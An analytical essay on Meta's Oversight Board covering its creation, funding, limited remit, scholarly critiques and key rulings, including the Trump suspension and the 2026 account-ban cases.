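# Meta's Oversight Board: does it constrain Facebook?

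## How Facebook built the board and what powers it received

The Oversight Board is a group of outside experts who decide whether particular posts may stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Facebook announced it in 2018 and named the first members in 2020. The company, which has called itself Meta since October 2021, still pays for it. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject the board's advice about company rules.

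The board deals with content moderation, which means deciding which user posts stay up, come down or reach fewer people, and carrying out those decisions. Facebook's software first compares each uploaded photo or video with a database of forbidden material. Users report other posts, and moderators around the world, many of them contractors, check those posts against the Community Standards, the company's published rules on what people may post. From April through September 2019, Facebook took down 4.28 billion items, including spam. American law leaves the company largely free to write its own rules because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private firms, and a 1996 statute shields platforms from most civil liability for what their users post.

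Defenders argue that the board has gained real independence and changed how Meta moderates. Critics answer that Meta let it rule only on matters of little consequence for the company. Much of this disagreement stems from the board's design, because Facebook wrote the documents that define its powers.

### Why Facebook wanted a board

Most of what outsiders know about the board's origins comes from the legal scholar Kate Klonick, who spent months sitting in on meetings of the Facebook team that designed it. She described the team's work in *The Facebook Oversight Board*, a 2020 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. Her conditions were that she could tape every interview and would not sign a nondisclosure agreement. Foundations, not Facebook, paid for the research. When she asked why the company had let her in, it told her that nobody else had asked. She suspected that Facebook also hoped her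 article would win over influential people and serve as proof of its openness. Her account is a strong source on what the designers debated but a weaker one on how the design works in practice, because she finished it before the board had decided any cases.

Until about 2009, a few dozen Facebook employees moderated content using a one-page list of things to delete, such as "Hitler and naked people", and otherwise relied on instinct. The company later wrote detailed rules but kept them secret until April 2018. Before 2018, users could appeal the suspension of an account but not the removal of a post.

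According to Klonick, the case that shook Facebook concerned "The Terror of War", Nick Ut's photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. In September 2016 Facebook removed the photograph from the page of the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland and suspended his account. A Norwegian newspaper protested on its front page, and Facebook backed down within days. It had removed the same photograph thousands of times before, from users who were unlikely to attract press coverage.

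By 2018 the complaints were about much more than single photographs. Journalists and politicians blamed Facebook for spreading disinformation before the 2016 American election and Brexit vote. In March 2018 the company acknowledged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained the data of 87 million users. United Nations investigators described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hatred in Myanmar, where mobs were attacking the Rohingya minority. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, had to testify before Congress and the European Parliament.

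A board could do little about most of this. Klonick thinks it appealed to Facebook largely for financial reasons, since a show of good faith might help against fines and threats of a break-up, and people who trust a platform stay on it and see its advertising. She also notes that Facebook could use the board more cynically, to deflect blame for decisions that angered the public.

### From a memo to a charter

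In January 2018 Noah Feldman, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, wrote a short memo proposing a "Facebook Supreme Court". His close friend Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, passed it to Zuckerberg. That same month, Facebook hired Brent Harris, who later led the team that designed the board. Academics and civil-liberties groups were meanwhile drafting the Santa Clara Principles, which similarly asked platforms to consider independent outside review of their removals.

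In an interview in April 2018, Zuckerberg compared the idea of an independent appeals body to a supreme court. On 15 November he announced that Facebook would create such a body by the end of 2019. He later told Klonick, in a recording that Radiolab (2021) broadcast, that it was "not sustainable over time for one person", or for one company, to make so many decisions about speech and safety.

Facebook spent the first half of 2019 asking people what the board should look like. The first workshop, in Singapore, began badly. Facebook had invited about forty guests to share their opinions and prepared no programme, but the guests expected to be told what the board would be. From then on, the organisers sat participants at tables of nine, gave them two invented cases and had them argue over whether each post should stay up. Facebook employees took notes at the tables and looked for potential board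 members who listened well and could change their minds.

The workshops, roundtables and town halls drew 650 people from 88 countries, and 1,206 people answered an online questionnaire. That is a small sample for a company with over two billion users. Workshop guests attended by invitation, and Facebook alone decided what to do with the feedback. Still, the feedback influenced the design. The team had nearly dropped the idea that every panel should include someone from the region concerned, but brought it back because participants kept asking for it. The plan also included a separate trust to hold the money, which was the participants' most common suggestion for keeping the board financially independent.

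### The documents and the money

The nine-page Charter, published in September 2019, sets out the board's powers in general terms. It provides for at least eleven members, and probably forty, who may serve up to three three-year terms. Members judge whether Facebook's decisions fit its own content policies and stated values: "voice", which the company puts first, then authenticity, safety, privacy and dignity. They must also pay attention to human rights norms on free expression. The Bylaws, published in January 2020, set out the procedure and narrowed the range of decisions the board could review at first.

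Two legal entities separate the company from the board. The Oversight Board Trust holds the money and owns Oversight Board LLC, which employs the staff and signs the members' contracts. In *Independence With a Purpose*, Thomas, Duda and Maurer (2019) identify the Trust as a noncharitable purpose trust under Delaware law. Such a trust holds property for an aim, in this case running an independent board, rather than for particular people, as an ordinary private trust does.

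Facebook put $130 million into the Trust and cannot take it back. This was enough to fund the board for about six years, or two terms of a member. The design team had also considered paying year by year, which would have let Facebook review the board's usefulness regularly. But the trustees would then have had to ask for money every year from the company whose decisions the board reviews. Another option was an endowment large enough for the board to live on its investments permanently. This would have ended the board's dependence on Facebook, but at the risk of permanently funding an institution that might fail. In 2022 Meta added another $150 million.

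### One appeal, step by step

Under the Bylaws of January 2020, a user whose photograph Facebook removes must exhaust the company's own appeals before going to the board. If the photograph stays down, Facebook issues a reference number, which the user takes to the board's separate website. There the user can explain why the company was wrong and why the case matters to other people. The board should rule within ninety days of Facebook's final decision.

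The board's staff sort the submissions using criteria set by a five-member committee, which then picks cases by majority vote. The board can hear only a tiny share of appeals. For each case selected, it convenes a panel of five. Four members are chosen at random, and the fifth comes from the region that the post mainly affects. The panel members' names are kept secret. The panel reads the user's statement, the history of the case and the company's reasons, and may ask outside experts for help. All arguments are made in writing, without a hearing.

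The panel then deliberates in private and decides by majority. It sends the full board a draft with its reasons and any dissent. If the draft doesn't win a majority of the board, a new panel rehears the case. If it does, the board publishes the decision and Facebook has seven days to comply, unless compliance would break the law. The order covers only that one photograph, and Facebook chooses whether to restore identical posts by other people.

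Facebook can also refer cases to the board. The board may turn down an ordinary referral, but in "exceptional circumstances", where a post could have urgent consequences offline, it must accept the case and rule within thirty days. Facebook may also ask for general advice, which the board may decline to give. On its website, the Oversight Board (2024) still describes the same path from internal appeal to binding decision, which is now open to Threads users and includes the option of a warning screen on posts that stay up.

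### Where Facebook kept control

Facebook is the defendant in every case the board hears, so Klonick asks how far the founding documents make the board independent of the company. She looks at jurisdictional independence (whether the board controls its own powers), intellectual independence (whether members can decide without pressure or bias) and financial independence.

The board's design is weakest on jurisdiction. Facebook gave up real power when it promised to carry out rulings it might dislike, but it kept control over which rulings the board could make. Only Facebook can expand the list of reviewable decisions in the Bylaws, after consulting the board and the trustees. Amending the Charter requires a majority of the trustees, a majority of the board and Facebook's agreement, which effectively gives the company a veto. Facebook can also rewrite the Community Standards, which the board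 has to interpret, at any time. Even the Trust's most promising power, founding new bodies, requires the company's consent. Klonick imagines the trustees using that power to create a kind of legislature through which users could help write the rules.

She judges the board's intellectual independence more favorably. The board picks its own cases, except in emergencies. Current and former Facebook employees cannot join. Trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling, and Facebook is not among those who may request a removal. After the founding phase, a committee of the board recruits new members and the full board votes on them.

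The founding phase is a problem for the board's independence because Facebook chose the first co-chairs and then picked the rest of the initial board with them. Neither the Charter nor the Bylaws sets a date for Facebook's role in selection to end, and company officials conceded to Klonick that Facebook might stay involved after the launch. Facebook also appoints the trustees, who formally appoint and remove members. The trustees serve five-year terms, for $200,000 a year under the original agreement, and the board cannot dismiss them. Klonick thought the members would become independent in the long run, but that assumes Facebook steps back.

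By January 2021 she was resting more of her case on the board's members. She said in The Markup's *Watching Over the Facebook Oversight Board* (2021) that they had staked their reputations on the project and were "not going to turn into patsies for Facebook". She may well be right about those individuals, but an argument about character has to be made again for each new member.

Klonick finds the board's financial independence meaningful because the gift is irrevocable, the Trust rather than Facebook pays the members, and the trust agreement guards against self-dealing by the trustees. Her reasoning applies to money already in the Trust, but not to the next grant. When the first six years' funds ran low, the company would again decide whether the board would continue, and everyone working there would know it.

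### What users gained

Klonick presented her research at more than a dozen universities and institutes before publishing it, and sorted the reactions into three camps. The pessimists saw a public-relations device that would help Facebook fend off regulation and draw attention away from its algorithms and targeted advertising. Some expected moderation to get worse, because Facebook might delete more carelessly once angry users could complain elsewhere, or might leave harmful posts up, since at the launch users could appeal only against removals. The realists did not object to the aim but thought that a few dozen people could never cope with Facebook's volume, and that trolls might swamp the system with submissions.

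The optimists contrasted the board with the earlier system, in which getting a post restored depended on knowing someone at the company or interesting a journalist. Now anyone with an active account could ask the board's independent members to review a removal, and if they took the case, Facebook had to follow their decision. Campaigners who objected to a rule could file many appeals against it to improve the odds that the board would examine it.

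Klonick shares much of this hope, but her experience counts against part of it. In January 2021 Facebook took down the page of an online show she hosted with Benjamin Wittes, along with his personal page, because he had used a QAnon hashtag to promote an episode about the attack on the Capitol. She told The Markup that both pages were back within half an hour because they had contacts at Facebook and Wittes had over 400,000 followers on Twitter. The board had existed for months by then, but going through contacts at Facebook was still much faster. Users had brought only four of the board's first seven cases; Facebook had referred the others.

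She concludes that users might expect democratic accountability but will more realistically get "participatory empowerment". In practice, this means procedures for finding out what the rule is, challenging a removal and, with luck, receiving written reasons from people outside the company. Users also had some part in the 2019 consultation, and members of the public can still comment on cases. But they cannot elect board members, amend the documents or change a rule. The Charter also doesn't grant them an enforceable right to free expression; it commits the company to weigh expression against its other values. Her forecast was sensible, but participatory empowerment is a rather low standard for judging the board, because participation that depends on a company's invitation can end when the company loses interest.

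### The structure today

At the end of 2025 the board had 21 members, about half the number planned in the Charter. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists six individual trustees, chaired by Stephen Neal, a trial lawyer. They include Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post, a Yale law professor who attended one of Facebook's first expert meetings on the project in October 2018. The same six names appear on an amendment to the LLC agreement that the Oversight Board (2023) published, so Meta has not used its power over appointments to bring in new trustees since then.

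More importantly, the board's co-chairs have joined the managers of the LLC, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025). Neal said this would bring strategy, budget and operations together. Under the 2019 agreement, the LLC's individual managers appointed the director who runs the staff and the spending, so people who decide cases now have a say in matters that the original design kept apart from them. That makes the board more self-governing, but a co-chair who helps draw up the budget also has reason to think about the goodwill of Meta, which funds the board, and the trustees were there partly to spare members that worry.

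In 2024 Meta added $30 million to the Trust, to last through 2027, while the board cut its own budget. In May 2026 co-chair Paolo Carozza announced new money to fund operations through 2028 in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, and praised Meta's "leadership in building and continuing to support" the board. He gave no amount, but MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* put it at $13 million, a tenth of the first grant. Sources for Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* described a steeper decline. They said Meta had cut its funding significantly in 2026, had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and had told members that it might stop paying after that. They also said that staff were expecting another round of layoffs and that Meta and the board were negotiating how the board's work could continue.

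## What the board may and may not review

Independent members are of limited use if the important decisions never reach them. When the board began taking cases in 2020, it could review only a few kinds of company decision. Facebook presented this as a starting point, but it still has not made most of the extensions it mentioned then.

### The remit at launch

At first the board could hear only cases about individual posts, photographs, videos and comments that Facebook had removed, whether users appealed or the company referred the case itself. The board could therefore tell Facebook to restore content but not to remove it. If Facebook rejected a user's report of a threat, the user could not appeal to the board.

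Product manager Fay Johnson presented the Bylaws in January 2020 and said Facebook wanted the board to be able to review every type of content listed in them "as quickly as possible" (Facebook 2020). Facebook also wrote that users would later be able to challenge decisions to leave posts up, and that the board would eventually review Groups and Pages. The board could not review product design or ranking, the software that decides how many people see a post, at all. Those omissions mattered because much of the anger at Facebook in 2018 was about how far falsehoods and hatred had spread, which depends on ranking as well as removals.

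Facebook opened the board to appeals about posts left up on 13 April 2021. The next big change took five years.

| Kind of decision | At launch | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Post removed | Users could appeal | Users can appeal |
| Post left up | Outside the remit | Users can appeal, since April 2021 |
| Account disabled | Users could not appeal | Users cannot appeal; first ruling, on a referral from Meta, in June 2026 |
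| Groups, pages, events, advertisements | Users could not appeal | Users cannot appeal; Meta may refer cases |
| Ranking and product design | Outside the remit | Outside the remit |

### The first ruling on a banned account

The board ruled on Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, at Facebook's request, but first reviewed a permanent ban on 4 June 2026. According to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers when Meta disabled it in 2025. Two posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and a third made a sexual accusation against her. Meta sent the board two other posts as examples of the account's behaviour. One used an anti-gay slur against politicians, and the other showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport and called for their deportation.

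The journalist had to complain twice through people she knew at Meta. After the first complaint, staff removed the sexual accusation but did not act on the threats. After the second, they found the threats and banned the account. The account's owner had almost enough strikes, or recorded violations, for an automatic ban. Meta instead used a separate rule that lets it ban an account immediately for an egregious safety risk.

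The board upheld the ban and all five removals. It then turned to Meta's wider system, which the digital-rights group SMEX thought was the real focus of the ruling. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for thirty days, but the restrictions only stopped the owner from broadcasting live. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts, so it had no penalty between a ban on live broadcasts and a permanent ban from the platform. One of its public pages said that a thirty-day restriction on posting could follow five strikes, while another said ten. The board also noted that a journalist without contacts at Meta would have had no recourse.

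Because the case was a pilot, the board set out principles for the whole industry instead of making formal recommendations, which Meta would have had to answer in public. The board said companies should explain their rules on bans, give banned users detailed reasons and a fair appeal, and publish meaningful figures. It said they should also share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. The board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases.

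More than 750 people and organisations submitted comments that met the board's terms. Many said that Meta had banned them after falsely accusing them of posting child sexual exploitation material, and that no human seemed to have looked at their appeals. Nobody has verified these claims, but they describe a different problem from the one Meta referred. The decision to ban a man who had threatened a journalist's life was easy, and reviewing it could not settle the harder question of how often Meta bans people by mistake. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta's own account of its dealings with the board, listed the case under "account appealability", although users still cannot appeal a ban to the board.

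The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced a second account case on 2 December. Meta had banned an Instagram account whose only post was its profile picture, which showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement, and the wartime ruler Ion Antonescu. The account's name contained a racial slur. This is a closer case than the first, because Meta acknowledges that it sometimes bans an account over a single element of its profile. The announcement is labelled "User Appeal", but according to its text, Meta referred the case and the banned user never appealed. The board had no statement from the account holder in the first case either, so it is developing its views on fairness to banned users without having heard from one as a party.

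### What remains out of reach

The Oversight Board's Bylaws (June 2025) bar the board from reviewing spam, private messages and anything posted through Marketplace, fundraisers or Facebook Dating. They also exclude WhatsApp, Messenger, Instagram Direct and the virtual-reality service Oculus. The board may not review decisions about intellectual property or decisions that Meta makes to meet a legal obligation.

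Another exclusion covers posts that are unlawful in a country connected with them, if allowing them could lead to "adverse governmental action" against Meta. This is broad enough that a government with a restrictive speech law and a credible threat against the company could keep a case away from the board. Meta decides whether the exclusion applies. It must give the board its reasons, but the Bylaws provide no way to contest them.

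The Bylaws say that people will be able to appeal decisions about groups, pages, profiles, events and advertisements "in the future". That wording remained more than five years after Facebook said it would move as quickly as possible. The Bylaws say the same about some posts that outside fact-checkers have rated false, although Meta had announced five months earlier that it was ending its American fact-checking programme.

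Meta may refer kinds of case that users cannot bring, which is how bans reached the board. Referrals can widen the board's remit, but they let Meta choose both the subject and the facts on which the board first considers it. The board can decline an ordinary referral but cannot find a better case on the same subject if users have no right to appeal.

### Too many decisions for any board

Even within its remit, the board reviews very little of what Meta does. Before the board launched, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in *Facebook's "Oversight Board"* (2019) that it could provide due process, meaning a hearing and an explanation for each person affected, in only a tiny fraction of cases.

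The board received an average of 3,537 appeals a day in 2022, according to *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek 2024). In the last quarter of that year, Meta acted on 35.6 million pieces of content a day and received 140,598 internal appeals a day. Appeals to the board therefore equalled about 0.01% of the company's actions and 2.5% of internal appeals. Douek's article gives the first figure as less than 0.0001%, which is a hundred times too small, apparently because the fraction was not converted into a percentage.

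The board has cited the appeals it receives as evidence of "enormous pent-up demand", and Douek is right to doubt it. But the 0.01% figure is also a poor measure. Meta's total almost certainly includes a lot of spam, which the board cannot review, and leaves out user reports that Meta rejected, even though the board can review those. The 2.5% figure is more informative, though it still counts both people with a serious grievance and people who would click any appeal button. Meta has said that when it invited users to add information to their appeals, only 2% of what they supplied was useful.

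By the end of June 2023, after about three years, the board had issued 45 decisions. The nine justices of the United States Supreme Court issued full opinions in 60 cases in their 2021 term alone. Douek adds that by then essentially every board decision was missing the deadlines in the Bylaws. This is partly because the board has few members and they work part-time. In April 2023 the board announced that 26 members was the best number for timely decisions, but when Douek's article appeared a year later, it had never had more than 23.

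The board also reported overturning 70% of the decisions it reviewed in its first year. This figure doesn't show how often Facebook was wrong, because the board picks difficult and important cases from more than a million appeals.

The board now has a quicker procedure for clear mistakes. When Meta concedes that it got a case wrong, a panel can publish a summary decision without a vote of the full board. This raises the number of rulings, but Meta has already reversed itself by then. Recommendations are more likely to reach large numbers of users, since a change to one rule can affect millions of posts. Turner reports that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025.

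### Douek and the authoritarian court

In 2019, Douek still saw two modest uses for the board. It could expose weaknesses in how Facebook made its rules, such as blind spots or a failure to revisit old policies. It could also give public reasons for disputed decisions, so that people who disliked a rule might still come to accept it. She thought the board might do this better without having the last word. This would resemble what constitutional lawyers call weak-form review, in which a court tells the legislature where it has gone wrong and the legislature may reply. The 2026 account ruling is a fair example of the first use, since the contradictory pages about strikes were the kind of defect an outsider would notice when reading Meta's rules together.

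When Facebook named the first members in 2020, she called the nature of the institution "still an open question", according to the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard. It might turn out to be a supreme court, a local court, an occasional consultant or a Potemkin court, meaning an impressive front with nothing behind it.

Douek's best-known comparison is between the board and courts under authoritarian rulers. When she made it in 2019, she stressed that "authoritarian" described unchecked executive power, which is normal in a company, and was not an insult. She returned to it in 2024 with several years of rulings to draw on. Authoritarian rulers tolerate courts because courts make the regime look legitimate, reassure investors and take the blame for unpopular decisions. A court that always obeys brings few of these benefits, so the ruler has to give up some real power. He limits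 how much he gives up by keeping the court away from the subjects that matter most to him. On her account, Meta gave the board's independence fairly strong protection but let it rule on very little.

This criticism is subtler than calling the board a sham. Douek found that Meta had not captured the board, which had asserted itself against the company, prompted reforms and revealed internal practices. She also criticized the board for avoiding hard questions and for how it measured impact, but neither criticism depends on its members obeying Meta.

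The comparison is hard to disprove, because whenever Meta widens the board's remit, a critic can reply that the new subject must have been safe. A fairer test is whether an extension causes the company trouble, and the one in April 2021 did. Without it, the board could not have ruled in 2023 on a threatening video from Cambodia's prime minister that Meta had left up, a case that put the company in conflict with a government. In 2024 Douek saw few signs that the remit would grow further, but two years later the board was reviewing bans. Even so, the main prediction has held up well. Advertising brings in most of Meta's money and ranking holds users' attention, and the board still reviews neither. In the account ruling, some members asked whether the design of Meta's platforms rewards provocateurs, but the board could only urge Meta to look into it.

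### Two replies

Laurence Helfer and Molly Land, in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* (2023), answer that international human rights courts began with similar limits. On this view, critics are judging a young institution by the standards of mature national courts. A body that depends on others to carry out its rulings has to build authority gradually, and a narrow remit at the start is a poor guide to how it will develop.

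The history is encouraging for the board, but human rights courts get their powers from treaties among many states, and no single state can rewrite a treaty to suit itself. The board answers to one company, which controls the list of reviewable decisions and funds it. Helfer and Land also compare budgets and caseloads, and Douek uses that comparison against the board. Among international human rights tribunals, only the European Court of Human Rights has a budget close to the board's, and it reviewed about 36,000 cases in 2021 while the board reviewed twenty.

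In *Meta's Oversight Board* (2023), David Wong and Luciano Floridi count greater transparency about moderation as a significant strength of the board and its limited remit as a significant weakness. The remit limits the transparency, because the board obtains information from Meta mainly by asking questions about cases and so learns most about the parts of the company that produce them. Meta may also refuse a request for information that it considers unnecessary for the decision, though it answered every question in the 2026 account case.

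### The rule changes of January 2025

Meta strained the arrangement on 7 January 2025, when it announced that it would replace fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States with Community Notes, short pieces of context that users write and rate. It also loosened its rules on hate speech, for example by allowing users to describe gay and transgender people as mentally ill.

Meta did not need the board's consent for these changes, though few decisions that year mattered more for speech on its platforms. Under the Bylaws, Meta may ask the board for a policy advisory opinion before it changes a rule. The board then makes recommendations on the general question. Meta did not ask for an opinion on these changes.

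The board responded to the new rules through cases it already had, and on 23 April 2025 it published its first rulings to take account of them. It criticised Meta for announcing the rules hastily and outside its regular procedure, without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights. It ordered the removal of three posts that had supported anti-migrant riots in Britain, while a majority let Meta leave up two videos that objected to transgender people using women's facilities and competing in girls' sport. It also made 17 recommendations, and in several it asked Meta to study how the changes were affecting vulnerable groups.

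Meta had to remove the three posts, but it only had to respond publicly to the board's 17 recommendations within sixty days. This is how the weak-form review Douek described in 2019 was meant to work, with the board criticising and the company answering. But such review works best when the rule-maker wants to hear criticism before committing itself, and Meta had announced the new rules more than three months earlier. The episode supports both parts of her later argument, since the board openly criticised its funder but had no power to undo what it criticised.

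In late 2025 the board accepted a request from Meta for an opinion on Community Notes. According to Turner, Meta wanted to know which factors to consider when introducing the notes outside the United States, and how to weigh them. Outside experts can usefully advise on this, particularly for countries where few users might write notes or where organised groups might abuse them. But Meta asked only for help expanding a system it had already chosen, and did not ask about its decision to drop American fact-checkers.

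### The election statement of October 2026

In autumn 2026, before the US midterm elections, Meta removed the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump. It also restricted advertising accounts belonging to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running in Brazil's election. Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics complained of suppression (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*).

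In a statement on 20 October, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) called the removal of the No Kings account an error that Meta's own safeguards should have caught. They asked why the account was not in cross-check, a programme that guarantees human review before Meta acts against certain important users. They said Meta had applied its fraud rules too aggressively in Lula's case and should have passed the matter to expert reviewers. They also repeated a request from an earlier case, about Brazil's 2022 election, for Meta to publish figures that would let outsiders judge its election work. Meta had published counts of stored advertisements and removed accounts, but nothing that showed how well its enforcement worked.

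The statement was not a ruling, and it mentioned no pending case about either incident. It did not require Meta to do anything, even to reply, as Meta must to a formal recommendation. Neither No Kings nor Lula's campaign could have appealed to the board, because the remit gives users no right to challenge action against a whole account or against advertising. The board could have ruled on either incident only if Meta had referred it.

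## The Trump suspension ruling and the activists' rival board

In January 2021, Facebook asked the board to review its suspension of Donald Trump's account, which led to what is still the board's best-known ruling. By the time of the referral, some of Facebook's critics had already formed their own group to criticize the board.

### The "Real Facebook Oversight Board"

The rival group launched on 25 September 2020, less than six weeks before the American presidential election. The Citizens, a British advocacy group, organised it. Its founder, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, had investigated the Cambridge Analytica affair. Engadget put the rival group's membership at about 25. Members included Yael Eisenstat, who had led Facebook's election-integrity work on political advertising; Damian Collins, a British member of parliament; and Derrick Johnson, president of the civil rights organisation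 NAACP. Leaders of Stop Hate for Profit, a campaign to boycott Facebook, also joined, according to Axios' *Facebook critics take on its Oversight Board* (2020).

Cadwalladr told NBC News that the group was "an emergency response". Facebook's own board did not expect to take appeals until mid to late October and could spend ninety days on each case, so it would not decide any cases before the vote. The group wanted action on voter suppression, election security and misinformation. Its members planned to use their public platforms to show how Facebook's algorithms promoted inflammatory posts and deceptive political ads.

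Despite its name, the group could not decide what stayed on Facebook. The columnist Kara Swisher was to host its first meeting on Facebook Live, and Axios thought the planned meetings looked more like media events than deliberations. It also obtained what appeared to be the project's pitch document, which promised "stunts, viral video, celebrity endorsement and skillful media management".

A spokesperson for the official board replied that it welcomed new efforts to encourage debate, but that its members were building an institution to make binding decisions, which took time to do well. The point about binding decisions was fair, since the rival group could not restore any posts, but the point about time was weaker. The advocacy group Accountable Tech had listed Facebook's missed deadlines in *Move Slow and Fake Things*. The company had not named any members until May 2020, well past its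 own target. Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, had also ruled out having the board consider false political advertisements before the election.

The activists argue that even a good ruling does damage. They say that Facebook pays for the board and wrote its rules, and that the board reviews individual decisions while most of the harm comes from Facebook's algorithms and business model. In their view, because the board resembles a court, its rulings lend credibility to a company that has not changed, and people who trust the board will then feel less need for regulation.

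Two members of the group, the early Facebook investor Roger McNamee and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, made this case in Time on 28 January 2021. They called the board "an illusion disguised as a remedy" and asked governments to break up technology monopolies, restrict the use of personal data and make executives personally liable for harm. Their claims about the board's funding and remit are largely accurate, but the claim about regulation is much harder to establish. The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022, when the board was already well known, and Congress had been failing to regulate social media long before the board existed.

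McNamee and Ressa also predicted that the board would treat the case as a matter of free speech under the First Amendment and recommend Trump's return, which they thought Facebook wanted because he was good for business.

### Two posts and an open-ended ban

According to the Oversight Board's *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR* (2021), Trump posted a one-minute video at 4:21 pm on 6 January 2021, while his supporters rioted at the Capitol, where Congress was counting the electoral votes. He told them to go home in peace, repeated his claim that the election had been stolen, and said "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed the video eighty minutes later. At 6:07 pm, as police were securing the building, he posted a written statement saying that victory had been taken from "great patriots" and added "Remember this day forever!" Facebook removed it within eight minutes and blocked him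 from posting for 24 hours.

The next day the company extended the block "indefinitely and for at least the next two weeks". On 21 January, the day after Joe Biden took office, it announced that it had referred the case to the board. Like any suspended user, Trump could not have appealed to the board himself. Facebook asked whether it had been right to bar him indefinitely, and how it should handle suspensions of political leaders in general.

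The board received 9,666 public comments, 97% of them from the United States and Canada. The American Center for Law and Justice, a conservative legal organisation, made a submission on Trump's behalf. It argued that both posts had called for peace, that "outside forces" had probably set off the riot, and that the board should defer to American law.

### The ruling of 5 May 2021

The board first applied Facebook's own rules. The Community Standard on dangerous individuals and organisations prohibited praise or support for people taking part in violent events that Facebook had designated, which included the storming of the Capitol. The board found that Trump plainly broke this rule by publishing kind words for the rioters during the violence.

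The board then turned to Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the United Nations treaty that protects free expression. Article 19 requires any restriction on speech to rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. The treaty binds states, but Facebook had endorsed UN principles that ask companies to respect human rights. The board declined to apply the First Amendment, though it noted that the amendment's principles were similar to those of Article 19 in many respects.

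The board judged whether the restrictions were necessary using the Rabat Plan of Action, a set of UN-backed criteria for deciding when speech incites violence. The criteria cover the context, the speaker's status and intent, the content and form of the words, their reach, and how imminent the harm is. Trump was a sitting president with at least 35 million followers on Facebook and 24 million on Instagram. He had spent weeks claiming fraud without evidence, and he was addressing people in the middle of a riot. The board said it could not be sure of his intentions, but that he "likely knew or should have known" his words might encourage violence. It concluded that Facebook had been right to restrict him on 6 January and to extend the restriction on the 7th.

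The board found that indefinite suspension had no clear basis in Facebook's rules, which provided only for removing posts, suspending an account for a fixed time or disabling it permanently. Facebook could not point to an earlier example. The board called the suspension a "vague, standardless penalty" and accused the company of trying to avoid its responsibilities by sending the matter to the board. It gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty, based on the gravity of the violation and the prospect of future harm, and to justify it. Trump remained suspended in the meantime.

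A minority of members thought the posts had also broken the rule against inciting violence. They would have considered Trump's earlier behaviour too, including his post "when the looting starts, the shooting starts" during the 2020 racial justice protests. They said that before restoring his account, Facebook should make sure he had stopped making unfounded claims of fraud, and should try to get him to withdraw his praise of the rioters.

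McNamee and Ressa's prediction was therefore wrong. The board had rejected the argument from American law and left Trump off the platform, and the dissenting members wanted to be stricter with him. Those positions are hard to reconcile with the idea that the board existed to give Facebook a commercially convenient answer. McNamee and Ressa's complaint that the board could not examine the company's systems was much better founded.

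### What Facebook kept from the board

The board asked Facebook 46 questions, of which the company refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. It would not say how its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts, or whether it had studied the role of its design choices in the events of 6 January. It also withheld answers about its suspensions of other politicians and about whether officeholders had contacted it over Trump's accounts. The reasons it gave included privacy, legal privilege, technical difficulty and the view that the board did not reasonably need the information.

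This left a gap in the ruling. To apply the necessity test, the board had to consider whether a milder measure would have worked. One obvious option was to stop amplifying Trump's posts earlier, but the board admitted that Facebook's silence made this difficult to assess. Although the gap hardly undermines the decision to block him during a riot, it prevented the board from working out how far Facebook had contributed to the emergency.

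Some of the answers Facebook did give were unreliable. It told the board that it had never applied its "newsworthiness allowance", which lets rule-breaking posts stay up in the public interest, to anything on Trump's accounts. A month later it admitted that this was wrong. Meta's *Case on former President Trump's suspension from Facebook* describes a rally video from August 2019 in which Trump mocked a man's weight. The violation was trivial, and Facebook found the mistake while collecting data in response to the board's recommendations. Even so, the board had published a false statement on a central point in the case because it couldn't check Facebook's answer.

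Cross-check, an extra review for some "high profile" accounts, is the more serious example. Facebook told the board that the review was meant to reduce mistakes and that the same rules applied to everyone. It also disclosed that moderators or software had initially marked twenty of Trump's posts as violations, but that the company had then decided they were not. The board asked Facebook to explain how it chose accounts for cross-check and to publish the programme's error rate beside that of ordinary moderation. The company published a short description and said that comparing error rates was "not feasible" because its measurement systems were not designed for the "small number of decisions" involved.

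In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published a very different account, based on internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had copied. Cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Some were exempt from enforcement, while others' rule-breaking posts stayed online awaiting reviews that often never happened. An internal review had called the practice "not publicly defensible". The following month, the board said that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. Facebook had not mentioned cross-check when it referred the Trump case, and did so only after the board asked whether his accounts had gone through ordinary moderation.

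The board deserves some credit. Its question led Facebook to officially acknowledge a system that outsiders had known about mainly from leaks, and its ruling drew attention to the system four months before the Journal's report. But the board could not search the company's files, and it took a whistleblower to show how large cross-check was and how badly it worked.

### From suspension to settlement

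Facebook responded on 4 June 2021, one month into its six-month deadline. It suspended Trump for two years, counted from 7 January, and published a scale of penalties, from one month to two years, for public figures who incite or celebrate violence during civil unrest. When a suspension ended, Facebook would assess whether the risk to public safety had receded, and could extend the suspension if it had not. A returning user would face harsher penalties for new violations.

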